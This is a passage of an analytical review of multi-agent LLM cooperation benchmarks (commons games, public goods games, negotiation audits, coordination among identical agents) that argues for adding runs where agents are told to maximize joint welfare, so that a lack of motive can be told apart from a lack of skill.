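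The paper doesn't make this comparison, but the match is very close and suggests that Grok mostly took what it needed each night until the reserve ran out. The same rule leaves no gap in either condition without scarcity, so Grok's perfect scores there aren't evidence of restraint. The resemblance to impatient users also doesn't show that Grok weighed the future at all, because following the rule doesn't require considering it.

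At the highest scarcity, the reserve can regain 9.17 kWh a night, 1.83 kWh less than the households need. Each agent could have covered its share of the shortfall with a small cut, switching off about half a kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible demand, or slightly more as the reserve wore down.

It is possible to estimate what the agents lost. The researchers' payoff formula counts a kWh from the grid as a loss of 1 and a kWh of switched-off demand as a loss of ½. Keeping the reserve near its best level for 24 rounds would cost the four households about 20 in total. Grok's agents bought 28 kWh from the grid, and the rest of the electricity they lacked, roughly 80 kWh, must have been demand they switched off, mostly after the reserve was empty. That comes to a loss of about 70. (The study's outcome measures leave out switched-off demand, so these figures are only approximate.)

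This helps with one of the limitations the researchers discuss. Their planner and selfish users face a game with no end, whereas the models' runs stopped after 24 rounds. Draining the reserve could in principle have been sensible in such a short game, but the estimate suggests that it wasn't for Grok.

The simple rule fits the other two models less well. Gemini's agents requested about 13.6 kWh a night in the first half of the harshest runs, more than they would have needed if they had stored all their spare electricity. They had probably contributed some of their spare electricity to the reserve, which loses 5% of every contribution, and then asked for it back. A purely selfish agent would have kept it in its own battery. Gemini's agents may have been trying to help, or may have misjudged which option was better for them.

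### What an instructed run could add

The planner shows that a policy for preserving the reserve exists, but not that these three models would have found it. The researchers calculated that policy using the full equations, while the agents had only a verbal description and the current readings.

The selfish benchmark's row of zeros is also less conclusive than it looks. The search stopped once it found no change that would improve a user's payoff by more than about 5%, and like the planner's search, it considered only fixed fractions. There may be another equilibrium in which all users drain the reserve because they expect the others to. A selfish agent with that expectation could drain the reserve and still be farsighted.

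Running the same experiment with a group goal would help narrow down the cause of the failure. If four Grok agents given that goal each switched off half a kWh and kept the reserve healthy, the better outcome was reachable, and the original failure came from their original goal or how they understood it. If they drained the reserve again, the result would be ambiguous for the same reasons as any failed run. A researcher could then ask each agent what tomorrow's reserve will be if all four request 2.75 kWh tonight. A wrong answer would suggest a lack of competence. If an agent answered correctly but still made the same request, uptake would be the more likely problem.

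The original prompt tells each agent to limit its own switched-off demand, which discourages the action that saves the reserve. Adding "maximize joint welfare" without removing that instruction would give the agents two conflicting goals. The original prompt also doesn't state that grid electricity counts twice as much as switched-off demand. Agents need these weights to maximize joint welfare, so the researcher should state them in both conditions.

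If agents succeed when told to cooperate, the instruction might have worked by making them think about the future rather than by making them less selfish. For an agent that values later rounds, self-interest and the group's interest are nearly the same here.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested three models with one prompt, used only groups of identical agents, and didn't try any remedy. Since higher reasoning effort helped only Gemini, it would be especially useful to know whether a group goal changes what the other two models do.

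### Games where cooperating takes no skill

In a linear public goods game, the best action for the group is to contribute everything, regardless of the number of rounds or what the other players do. A player may choose not to contribute, but it almost certainly knows how to.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play such a game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. When N agents share a pool, agent i earns

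πᵢ = (20 − cᵢ) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / N

where cᵢ is its own contribution. With all seven in one pool, contributing a token returns only about 0.23 to the contributor but raises the group's total by 0.6. In the formula V = u + λW, an agent should contribute if λ, the extra weight it gives to the group, is above about 1.3. An agent told to maximize joint welfare should contribute all 20 tokens.

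In the full game, agents also chose between a pool where members could reward and punish one another and a pool where they couldn't. They received another 20 tokens each round, so each agent would earn 52 if all contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The researchers didn't give the agents any goal. The table counts an agent as a free rider when it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
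|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. Motive is a much more natural explanation for o1-mini's low contributions than lack of skill, because smaller and simpler models gave more. These agents apparently thought the goal of the game was their own payoff, and they weren't disobeying anyone, since nobody had told them to serve the group.

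The evidence that reasoning itself causes free riding is weaker. All these models are old by now, and they differ in more than how long they reason. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of a single model, o3-mini, average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6.

But o3-mini's payoff fell as its contributions rose. At high effort, its agents earned 37.0 a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Their contributions alone should have brought them about 47.5. Punishment probably accounts for the missing 10.5, because each token an agent spends on it also takes 3 from the target. A group can therefore contribute generously and still earn little, so a researcher interested in joint welfare needs to look at payoffs as well as contributions.

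The linear public goods game, played without punishment, would be a good way to check whether agents that fail in a commons adopted the goal they were given. A researcher could instruct the same models to maximize joint welfare in both games. Agents that contribute everything in the public goods game but empty the lake probably adopted the goal but lacked the skill to pursue it. If agents keep their tokens, they haven't shown that they adopted the goal, so the researcher can infer little about their competence from their result in the lake.

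The public goods game requires more concern for the group than the earlier fish pool. Contributing requires a λ above 1.3, while leaving the eleventh fish in the pool requires only 0.6. An agent that passes the public goods game should therefore care enough about the group to fish sustainably, provided it gives the group the same weight in both games.

The game also has to be linear. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a collective risk game as well, where the group gets its benefit once a certain number of agents cooperate. Further cooperation is wasted, so the best outcome has exactly that number cooperating. Even agents that all aim for the highest total can miss it, because they have to settle who contributes and who doesn't.

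## Bargaining: value that neither side obtains

Losses in bargaining are harder to see than the damage when agents empty a fish pool. Two agents can reach a friendly deal that both prefer to no deal and never notice that another deal would have given each of them more.

### Two issues and one trade

Suppose agents A and B are negotiating a supply contract and have only the delivery date and the payment date left to settle. A gets 8 points for its preferred delivery date and 2 for its preferred payment date. For B, the numbers are 2 and 8. If they compromise on the midpoint for an issue, each gets half its points for that issue.

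| Deal | A's points | B's points | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A sets the delivery date, B sets the payment date | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A sets the payment date, B sets the delivery date | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A sets both dates | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Splitting both issues gives each side 3 fewer points than the trade in the second row, even though the split looks fair. A Pareto efficient deal can also be a poor one. The deal in the last row is Pareto efficient because every other deal would give A fewer points, yet its total is 6 points below the optimum.

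Suppose both agents want the highest total, but each knows only its own points. If B's points are 2 and 8, A should insist on the delivery date and give up the payment date. If B's points are 9 and 1, the same deal yields only 9 in total, and the best deal is the reverse, which yields 11. A can't work out which case it is in just by wanting the highest total. It could guess, but it has to learn B's priorities to find the best deal reliably.

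Agents that share a goal can tell each other their points. Selfish agents have a reason to hide them, because if A reveals how much the delivery date matters to it, B can demand a lot in return for agreeing to A's date. A missed trade could therefore come from selfish secrecy, or from agents failing to ask the right questions or understand the answers.

Many negotiation games also forbid agents to reveal their scores, which complicates the test. If the rule stays in place, even skilled agents who are trying to cooperate may miss the optimum. If the researcher lifts it only for the instructed agents, any improvement could come from their freer communication rather than from the instruction to cooperate. The safest design is probably to run both the instructed and the ordinary conditions with and without the rule.

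### An audit of 160 negotiations

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, measured these losses exactly. Their agents negotiated job offers and supply contracts with five issues and five possible outcomes per issue, giving 3,125 possible deals. Each side had a private table of points. The sides weighted two issues differently, so they could trade, and had opposed interests on a third. On a fourth, both wanted the same outcome, though neither knew this at the start. The fifth mattered little to either.

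Of the 160 pairs, 96.2% reached a deal. Only one of those 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value.

The Pareto rate makes the agents look worse than they were, because it counts a deal that is almost Pareto-optimal the same as a terrible one. The researchers therefore compared the agents' deals with a deal drawn at random from those both sides would accept.

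| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Missed the outcome that both sides wanted | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents did slightly better than chance on joint value and no better than chance on the other two measures. Deception doesn't seem to be the main reason for these results. Losses were 19.5% among agents told to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6% among agents allowed to misrepresent them, a difference that could be due to chance.

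Whether this is a competence result depends on what the agents were trying to do. The paper lists what each agent saw (the issues, its own points, the lowest score it should accept, and the conversation) and describes the rule about honesty, but it doesn't state a goal or print the negotiation prompt. An agent with a private table of points will probably try to raise its own score, and it can do so while telling the truth. The study therefore provides S for an unstated goal, but not C, because it has no instructed condition.

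The issue on which both sides agreed is more revealing. A selfish agent, a generous one and one that cares only about the total would all be glad to settle on the outcome that both sides want. To miss it, the agents must have failed to discover that they agreed, even though they could talk. An issue like this gives the researcher a check on competence that hardly depends on motive. (An agent that hides its preference as a bluff could also miss it, but bluffing can't explain much if honest agents lost nearly as much value.)

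Li and colleagues also had a model read the finished conversations and report what the other side wanted. It named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they gave the model a table of points that matched the other side's, its accuracy was 66.6%. With an opposed table and the same conversations, its accuracy fell to 51.6%, which shows that the model was partly assuming that the other side shared its priorities.

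This habit could keep even a well-intentioned agent from noticing a trade. If A assumes that B also values the two dates at 8 and 2, every deal in the table at the start of this section seems to total 10 points, so trading looks no better than splitting. But the audit doesn't show that misreading caused much of the loss. The pairs that understood each other better still lost 20.0% of the value, compared with 21.3% for the rest, and a single model did all of the reading.

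An instructed run would be easy to add. The researchers could tell both agents to maximize their combined points and let them share their tables. If the points for separate issues add up, finding the best deal takes 25 small sums, one for each outcome of each issue. If the agents still lost a fifth of the value, the cause would be a lack of competence or a failure to follow the instruction, since the information they needed would have been available to them.

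### Shopping agents that wanted a good deal

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built a larger benchmark called AgenticPay, in which buyers and sellers negotiate a price along with terms such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. Each side's payoff is

buyer's payoff = V − p + value of the terms to the buyer

seller's payoff = p − K + value of the terms to the seller

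where V is what the product is worth to the buyer, K is what it costs the seller, and p is the price. When we add the two payoffs, p cancels out. Haggling over the price only moves money from one side to the other, so two agents that have agreed to trade can raise their joint welfare only by choosing better terms.

In the deals they reached, the agents obtained on average between 57% (InternVL3-38B) and 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of the maximum joint value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. These rates aren't comparable with the 0.7% in the previous study, because here the frontier appears to include deals within 5% of the maximum.

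Liu and colleagues conclude that current models have learned to negotiate but not to create value, but the models were never asked to create value for both sides. The prompt describes the buyer as "looking for a good deal" and the seller as "trying to maximize profit while being reasonable," and it instructs both to keep their private values confidential. Like the previous study, this one has an ordinary condition but no condition in which the agents are told to cooperate.

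Part of the shortfall may come from the form that agents fill in before each message. It asks for the opponent's lowest or highest acceptable price, the opponent's tactics and the agent's own strategy. There is no line for which terms the opponent cares about, so the form directs attention to the price, the one part of the contract that can't create value. (Qwen3-VL-32B did worse without the form, so adding a line would probably be better than removing it.)

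AgenticPay contains some evidence of incompetence that doesn't depend on the agents' motives. InternVL3-38B's average drops from 57% of the maximum to 29%, and Gemini's from 67% to 54%, if failed negotiations count as zero and so do deals that leave one side worse off than no deal. Few negotiations ran out of time (8.2% of InternVL3-38B's tasks and 0.6% of Gemini's), so most of the drop seems to come from deals in which one side agreed to a loss. A selfish agent shouldn't accept such a deal. An agent that cares about the total might, but the rules treat the deal as invalid, so accepting it doesn't help the group.

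AgenticPay's main score is a poor way to judge the effect of adding a group goal, because it depends on the product of the two payoffs and so rewards equality as well as joint welfare. Agents that maximize joint welfare could therefore score lower than agents that don't. If two agents obtain the whole maximum and divide it 90 to 10, the quality part of their score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If they obtain only 70% of the maximum and divide it evenly, the quality part is 4 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.49.

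### Greedy and compromising negotiators

A few studies have changed what the agents are told to want. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a sports complex. The agents represented the company that wants to build it, a ministry that would help pay for it, an environmental group, a union, the neighboring cities and a governor. Each agent has secret scores for the possible deals and a minimum score. After 24 turns the company proposes a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimum scores of the company, the ministry and at least three others. Only 55 of the 720 possible deals would pass.

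In the basic version, the prompt encourages all six agents to compromise. In other versions, it tells one or two of them to get as much as they can for themselves while still aiming for an agreement. The table shows the results for GPT-4, which was the best model in the study but is now very old.

| Agents | Negotiations that ended in a passing deal |
|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% |
| Two greedy agents that benefit from the project | 65% |
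| Greedy environmental group | 57% |
| Greedy company | 27% |

With about 20 runs per version, only the drop to 27% is clearly larger than chance would explain. The failures with a greedy company came from that company's goal, since the same model usually found a passing deal when everyone compromised.

The prompt, however, told the compromising agents to look for a balanced deal that others could accept, rather than to maximize joint welfare. A deal that barely meets five minimum scores counts as a full success. The 81% therefore measures how often these agents could agree, not how much joint value they could have obtained.

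Abdelnabi and colleagues also varied the instructions on how to reason while still telling agents to compromise. In the best version, agents inferred what the others wanted, chose a deal and planned their next turn. When the prompt also had them calculate their own scores for earlier deals and list three candidates, success fell from 81% to 15%. Listing candidates seems to have led GPT-4 to favor deals that scored higher for itself. Instructions on how to reason can thus affect which goal an agent's choices serve, even when the stated goal stays the same. A researcher who had tried only the longer prompt would have badly underestimated what these agents could achieve together.

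### A cooperative player with a human partner

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses the wording closest to the test's own instruction. In its Bargaining Table game, two players see a board with several disks of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to itself or to the other. If they agree about a disk, the player they both chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

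For joint welfare, it doesn't matter who gets a disk, only that the players agree. The disks in the ten games seem to be worth 104 points in total, because two players who both claim everything lose 20.8 points each. If the players disagree about disks worth K points, the group misses out on K and pays two penalties of 0.2K, so

joint welfare = 104 − 1.4K

The researchers paired OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of human players. Some prompts added no goal, while others told the model to maximize its own payoff or to "maximize the total payoff of both players." Another prompt gave a method instead of a goal, telling the model to anticipate the other player and prefer disks that player was unlikely to pick. The table shows the sum of the average payoffs of the model and its human partner.

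| Added instruction | Joint welfare, 20B | Joint welfare, 120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 60.6 |
| Maximize your own payoff | 40.3 | 58.8 |
| Maximize the total payoff | 48.0 | 62.0 |
| Anticipate the other player | 50.7 | 61.6 |

Telling the models to maximize the total added about one point, which may be due to chance. A simple scripted player that gives each disk to whoever is closer reached 65.6 points with the same human partners. The usual interpretation is that these models already played nearly as cooperatively as they could and missed most of the remaining points because they lacked skill. That seems plausible for the smaller model, which finished 17.6 points below the scripted player.

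But the smaller model reached 50.7 when the prompt gave it a method, so 48.0 wasn't its limit. It might not have found that method by itself, though.

Another reason for caution is that the gap between the greedy and cooperative prompts is a poor measure of how much the model's motive changed. GPT-oss-120B earned 27.3 points for itself when told to maximize its own payoff and 29.1 when told to maximize the total. A script that claims every disk would have earned 37.5 against the same human players, so the model was either bad at being greedy or didn't really try.

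The researchers could give the group goal only to the model, because the human partners had made their choices before it played. This also isn't a full instructed condition, then. To reach 104 points, the model would have had to match every human choice without seeing any of them.

### Games with no room for improvement

Some games can't show whether a group goal helps. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a lamp, the seller would accept anything above $60, and they negotiate only the price. Any price in that range gives them a joint gain of $40. If ordinary agents always reach a deal, then W*, C and S are all 40, and telling the agents to maximize joint welfare doesn't change their joint gain, whatever their motives and skills.

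Agents can also have room to improve their outcome in ways the researchers' measure doesn't capture. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) reran the six-party negotiation with newer models. GPT-4o Mini reached a passing deal in 8 of 10 negotiations. In those 8, a better deal couldn't have raised the success rate, because a deal either passes or fails. The researchers also had the company's agent propose a deal without hearing from the other parties, and in many scenarios it did about as well as the full group. The names and descriptions of the parties apparently reveal much of what they want, so even a high success rate is weak evidence of how well agents learn each other's priorities by talking.

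García and colleagues also checked whether deals were Pareto efficient. This test becomes more lenient as more parties join, because a change that hurts even one party is not a Pareto improvement. On every issue in the original version of this game, the company ranks the options in the opposite order from either the cities or the environmental group, so changing any one issue in any of the 720 deals hurts at least one party.

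The parties can still trade across issues, but that often fails too. Suppose the current deal has the company pay the cities £100 million and reserve half of the new jobs for union members. Doubling the payment and dropping the job guarantee would give the company 2 more points, the ministry 8 and the cities 9, and the environmental group wouldn't care. The union would presumably lose, so the change isn't a Pareto improvement. It would still raise joint welfare if the union and the governor together lost fewer than 19 points.

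An instructed run could therefore increase the group's total a lot while the share of Pareto efficient deals stayed the same. Before running any agents, a researcher can calculate the joint welfare of the best deal and of a random acceptable deal. If the two are close, the researcher can't use the game to tell a lack of skill from a lack of motive. In the audit by Li and colleagues, a random acceptable deal lost 24.1% of the joint value, which left plenty of room for an instruction to make a difference.

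## Coordination between identical agents

Agents can fail even when they share every goal and have nothing to hide from each other. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, but some tasks require them to make different ones.

### Two agents and two slots

Suppose two copies of a model each need to book one of two time slots on a machine. Each wants only what is best for the pair, but they book at the same moment and can't communicate. Both get their work done if they pick different slots, but if they pick the same one, the machine cancels both bookings.

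If two identical agents follow the same deterministic rule, such as "take the first slot," they always collide. A cleverer rule doesn't help. If one agent chooses the second slot because it expects the other to take the first, its copy reasons the same way and also chooses the second.

Identical agents do better by choosing at random. If two agents each pick the first of two slots with probability p, they end up in different slots with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is ½, so they can succeed at most half the time. If four agents choose at random among four slots, 24 of the 4⁴ = 256 equally likely combinations give every agent its own slot, a success rate of about 9%.

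Yuan and colleagues prove that choosing evenly is the best that agents with identical probabilities can do. For N agents and K slots, their highest possible success rate is

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Someone who could assign the slots would succeed every time, so the computed optimum is 100%. As with the two fishing crews, none of the gap between 9% and 100% is evidence of a lack of competence.

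The attainable score rises quickly once something tells the agents apart. The table shows how often every agent gets its own slot.

| What the agents can use | Two agents, two slots | Four agents, four slots |
|---|---|---|
| One deterministic rule | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice, one round | 50% | 9% |
| Random choice and memory, average over ten rounds | 90% | 79% |
| One message each, containing a random number from 1 to 100 | at least 99% | at least 94% |
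| Numbered labels | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, the two agents choose at random until they differ, then keep their slots. They collide in the first round half the time, in the second a quarter of the time, and so on. That adds up to about one failed round in ten. (With four agents, any agent that is alone in its slot keeps it, and the others choose again among the free slots.)

Memory doesn't help identical agents avoid collisions unless they also randomize. After a collision, both agents have seen the same thing, so a deterministic rule sends them to the same slot again. *LoopBench* (2025), in which agents in a ring try to choose a different color from their neighbors, omits deterministic greedy rules as a baseline because they provably fail. Its rings have an odd number of agents and only two colors, so at least one pair of neighbors must choose the same color whatever the agents do.

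Messages also fail to coordinate identical agents if both send the same one. If two agents both write "I'll take the first slot," they still don't know who should go first. They could instead send random numbers and agree that the agent with the higher number takes the first slot. Identical messages may be why communication had so little effect in *DPBench* (2026), which is based on the dining philosophers, a classic computing problem. Philosophers at a round table share one fork with each neighbor and need two forks to eat, so nobody can eat if everyone picks up the left fork at once.

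When five agents chose simultaneously without messages, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages just before the choice made no statistically significant difference. Deadlocks fell to zero when the prompt gave a fixed order for picking up forks or had one agent reverse its order. Both prompts contain the solution, as does the sentence about sustainable catches in GovSim.

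### Focal points and team reasoning

Being identical helps agents who have to make the same choice, but players who aren't identical also match surprisingly often. Aharon and colleagues give the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they name the same one. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, options that stand out to everyone for reasons other than their payoffs.

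It is harder to explain why a rational player should choose the option that stands out. Suppose two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 points each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. High is obviously better, but a player who asks "what should I do, given what the other will do?" can't conclude that they should choose it. If the other player will choose Low, then Low is the best choice, and the other player faces the same problem.

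The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in these situations use team reasoning. Each player asks "what should we do?", finds the best plan for the pair, which is for both to choose High, and does their part.

Team reasoning can also explain focal points. Suppose two players must pick the same ball from three red balls and one blue one. If both follow the rule "pick a red ball," they match a third of the time. If both follow "pick the odd one out," they always match, so that rule is better for the team. The rule only works if both players notice the colors, which is why Bacharach emphasized how players describe their options to themselves.

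An agent told to maximize joint welfare has the team's goal but may not use team reasoning. Two such agents could both choose Low because each expects the other to. That would be a failure of competence, even though both had adopted the goal and could do the arithmetic.

Team reasoning does not solve the two-slot problem either. Both agents can see that the best plan is for each to take a different slot, but without labels neither can tell which slot to take. The best rule they can both follow is to choose at random, so they still have only a 50% chance of taking different slots.

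Aharon and colleagues tested focal points by giving language models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told the models either just to pick an answer or to try to match another player. The models matched one another more often than people did when the task was just to pick an answer. When the task was to match, their advantage narrowed, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

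The models scored high without a common goal, which suggests that they often matched because they were similar, not because they were trying to. A researcher who saw only the scores from the coordination prompt could easily attribute these matches to the instruction.

Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in the shuffled list. But asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised the models' scores to at least the human level, so they were capable of scoring higher than they had before.

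### Matching and differing in one-shot games

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared games where agents must choose the same action with games where they must choose different ones. Two copies of a model played each game once, without exchanging messages, and were told that they were playing against the same model. Each copy saw the payoff table, with 2 to 10 possible actions, and gave a probability for each action. The researchers tested 11 small open-weight models and two more capable hosted models.

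They converted the pair's average joint payoff, a, into a score:

score = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N

score = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N

O and W are the best and worst joint payoffs in the table. N is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, where both players use the same probabilities. In the game with two slots, agents that always pick the same slot score −1, agents that choose between the slots with equal probability score 0, and agents that always pick different slots score 1.

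Most models scored above zero in games where both players do well by making the same choice. But when the players had to choose different actions, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. With two slots, a model would score −0.5 if both copies put about 85% of their probability on the same slot.

The prompt told each agent to maximize its own reward, so this was an ordinary condition. That instruction matters little when both players gain by choosing differently, because selfish and group-minded agents then have the same goal. The agents could also have scored zero by giving equal probabilities, so the low scores look like a failure of reasoning. Selfishness matters more in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the hosted models, scored only about half of what was possible.

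Both hosted models did very well when their copies had to make different choices. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, which in the two-slot game would mean choosing different slots at least 93% of the time. Truly identical agents can't do that, and Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player index to break the tie. But they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If those labels appeared in the prompts, the hosted models probably used them, and the open-weight models missed a solution that was also available to them.

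The researchers also ran games with two teams of two or three agents. When the agents had three actions to choose from, most models scored below zero in nearly every type of game. The researchers left out the hosted models because of the cost, so it isn't clear whether more capable models would also struggle in teams.

### What a label is worth

Yuan and colleagues studied the same problem over several steps. Their coordination game, DivvyBench, gives two agents, called Leader and Follower, ten steps to collect eight balls. Only one agent may pick a light ball, while a heavy ball needs both. Other versions use survey areas or rooms instead of balls. The agents can't communicate, but they see the results of earlier steps.

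The prompt gives the agents a team goal of collecting all the balls in as few steps as possible, and they have no individual payoffs. In the test's terms, every run is an instructed run. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its thinking mode turned off.

The table shows how often the agents finished in time. The last row isn't in the paper, but follows from the rules.

| How the agents choose | Only light balls (must differ) | Only heavy balls (must match) |
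|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Predicting the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% |
| Picking a remaining ball at random | about 98% | below 0.1% |

The researchers' Theory of Scene prompt instructs each agent to consider what a task requires of the team, and to divide or share the targets in a fixed order according to the agents' roles. Like the *DPBench* prompts, it contains most of the plan.

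Random choice does so well with light balls because the agents need only four successful steps out of ten. Yuan and colleagues calculate that identical agents have at most a 27% chance of finishing in four steps, but that limit hardly matters when they have ten. The agents being identical therefore can't explain the 40.7% in the first row. Those agents had labels and a shared goal, yet did far worse than two agents choosing at random.

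The researchers also removed the labels while keeping their method. At temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's output, the agents finished with light balls in one of 150 episodes. The names A0 and A1 raised the share to 92.7%, and Leader and Follower raised it to 100%, although either pair is enough to tell the agents apart.

Researchers often choose temperature 0 to make their results repeatable. Here, unlabeled agents can score almost nothing at that setting, so a failure would be due to the researcher's settings rather than the agents' competence. At temperature 0.7, the unlabeled agents finished only 12.7% of the time. The rules allowed a much better result at that temperature, but the model's choices weren't varied enough to reach it.

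The order in which targets are listed can decide whether the agents succeed. When one agent saw the targets in reverse order, agents using ordinary reasoning succeeded 94.7% of the time with light balls but never with heavy ones. Both agents had apparently been choosing from the top of the list. With Theory of Scene, they still succeeded with heavy balls 93.3% of the time, often by sorting the names alphabetically. A researcher comparing an ordinary condition with an instructed one should therefore use the same labels, list order and temperature in both.

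### A commons without conversation

When Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without conversation, the five agents differed only in their names, A0 to A4. Under the best plan, every agent takes the same amount, so identical agents should find it easier than the light balls.

But the prompt told each agent to maximize its own long-run harvest. The average total of 400 with Theory of Scene therefore comes from agents with individual goals and a cooperative way of thinking, and can't be used as the most the group could harvest if told to cooperate. The totals behind that average also varied widely, with 550 units taken from the lake, 397 from the river and 254 from the pasture, although the arithmetic is the same in all three stories.

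In longer runs, the researchers traced the collapses to a single round. The agents normally took half the pool between them, which is sustainable, but in that round they divided up the whole pool. This looks like a reasoning error, and one such error can end a commons game.

Taking half each round has another drawback, which may explain some of the low totals. If the pool has fallen to 60 units, the agents take 30 and the remaining 30 double to 60. The pool never recovers, so the group keeps harvesting 30 units a round when it could have had 50.

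Identical agents also have trouble coordinating when the group grows. With 100 agents and a full pool, the sustainable share is half a unit each, but agents can take only whole units. Half of them have to take one unit while the other half take nothing, so they need a way to decide who takes one.

### A group that never formed a plan

When agents fail to coordinate, they can also seem to have failed at a shared purpose they never had. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a trading game called Shape Factory. Each agent can make its specialty shape for $15 and any other shape for $40, and its orders are always for shapes outside its specialty. Each shape an agent makes for itself instead of buying from a specialist costs the group an extra $25.

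As the deadline approached in one run with ten agents, an agent described the team as "active but fragmented". Another stopped trading and made five types of shape by itself. Chen and colleagues class this as a failure to coordinate around the shared goal.

However, the prompt told each agent to "maximize monetary balance while making progress toward order completion." The agents had individual goals, so the run can't show that agents with a common goal failed to form a plan. It also doesn't show that selfishness was the cause, since both sides gain from trading at any price between $15 and $40. With little time left, making the shapes alone may have been the quickest option.

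In an instructed run, all ten agents would have instructions to maximize their combined balance. Two agents specialize in each shape, so the group would still have to agree on who supplies whom. But the agents have names, different specialties and 15 minutes to talk, so a low score would be much stronger evidence of poor coordination than a collision between two copies that don't communicate would be.

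## How to report the result, and what it leaves out

An instructed score is much easier to interpret alongside four other numbers from the same environment. The table gives made-up results for the fish pool, with ten runs per condition. It adds a condition where agents receive both the group goal and a method, which is for each agent to take one fish less than a tenth of the pool every month. The scripted agents follow the same rule, so each takes 9 fish from a full pool.

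| | Average catch | Lowest and highest | Runs that lasted all year | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary condition | 150 | 100, 250 | 0 of 10 | 25% |
| Instructed condition | 330 | 100, 600 | 4 of 10 | 55% |
| Instructed condition with the method spelled out | 470 | 145, 540 | 8 of 10 | 78% |
| Scripted reference | 540 | 540, 540 | 10 of 10 | 90% |
| Computed optimum | 600 | | | 100% |

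The group goal added 180 fish. If both prompts gave the same information, the agents' ordinary goals are the natural explanation for that part of the loss.

Spelling out the method added another 140. The instructed agents probably had trouble finding a safe plan or trusting the others to follow one. But some of the 140 could have come from agents that ignored the group goal and still obeyed a simple rule, so the report should include the results of any checks on whether agents took up the goal.

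The agents with the method still caught 70 fewer fish than the script, although both had the same rule. Two of the ten groups broke the rule and emptied the pool, so this gap suggests that the agents had trouble carrying out a plan they knew. The last 60 fish are lost because the script is cautious, not because of the agents. Four instructed groups caught 600, more than the script did.

Yadav and colleagues tested the group goal alone before adding their policy instructions. If they had put both into one prompt and compared it only with the ordinary condition, they would have seen the catch rise by 320 fish, and most readers would have attributed the whole increase to motive.

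It also helps to give the method to agents that keep their ordinary goals. If they caught 440 fish, the method alone would add 290, and the group goal would add only 30 more. That wouldn't contradict the 180 fish in the table. Restraint benefits each agent in the fish pool, so a group goal makes less difference to selfish agents that know how to fish sustainably. How much of a loss comes from motive can therefore depend on what the agents already know.

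### Two ratios

Researchers can summarize the result in two ways:

share of the optimum = C / W*

share of the shortfall recovered = (C − S) / (W* − S)

In the table, the instructed agents reached 330 / 600 = 55% of the optimum and recovered 180 / 450 = 40% of the shortfall.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses a version of the second ratio, called performance gap recovery, to measure how much a strong model gains when a weaker one trains it. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, explains that a score of 0.5 on such a ratio means the agent closed half the gap, and a negative score means it did worse than the baseline.

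The share of the optimum depends on the scale's zero point. If every agent received 100 free fish, all the totals would rise by 500, and the instructed agents would reach 830 / 1,100 = 75% of the optimum without fishing any better. The share of the shortfall recovered would still be 40%, because the differences between the totals would not change.

However, that second ratio becomes unstable when the ordinary agents are already close to the optimum.

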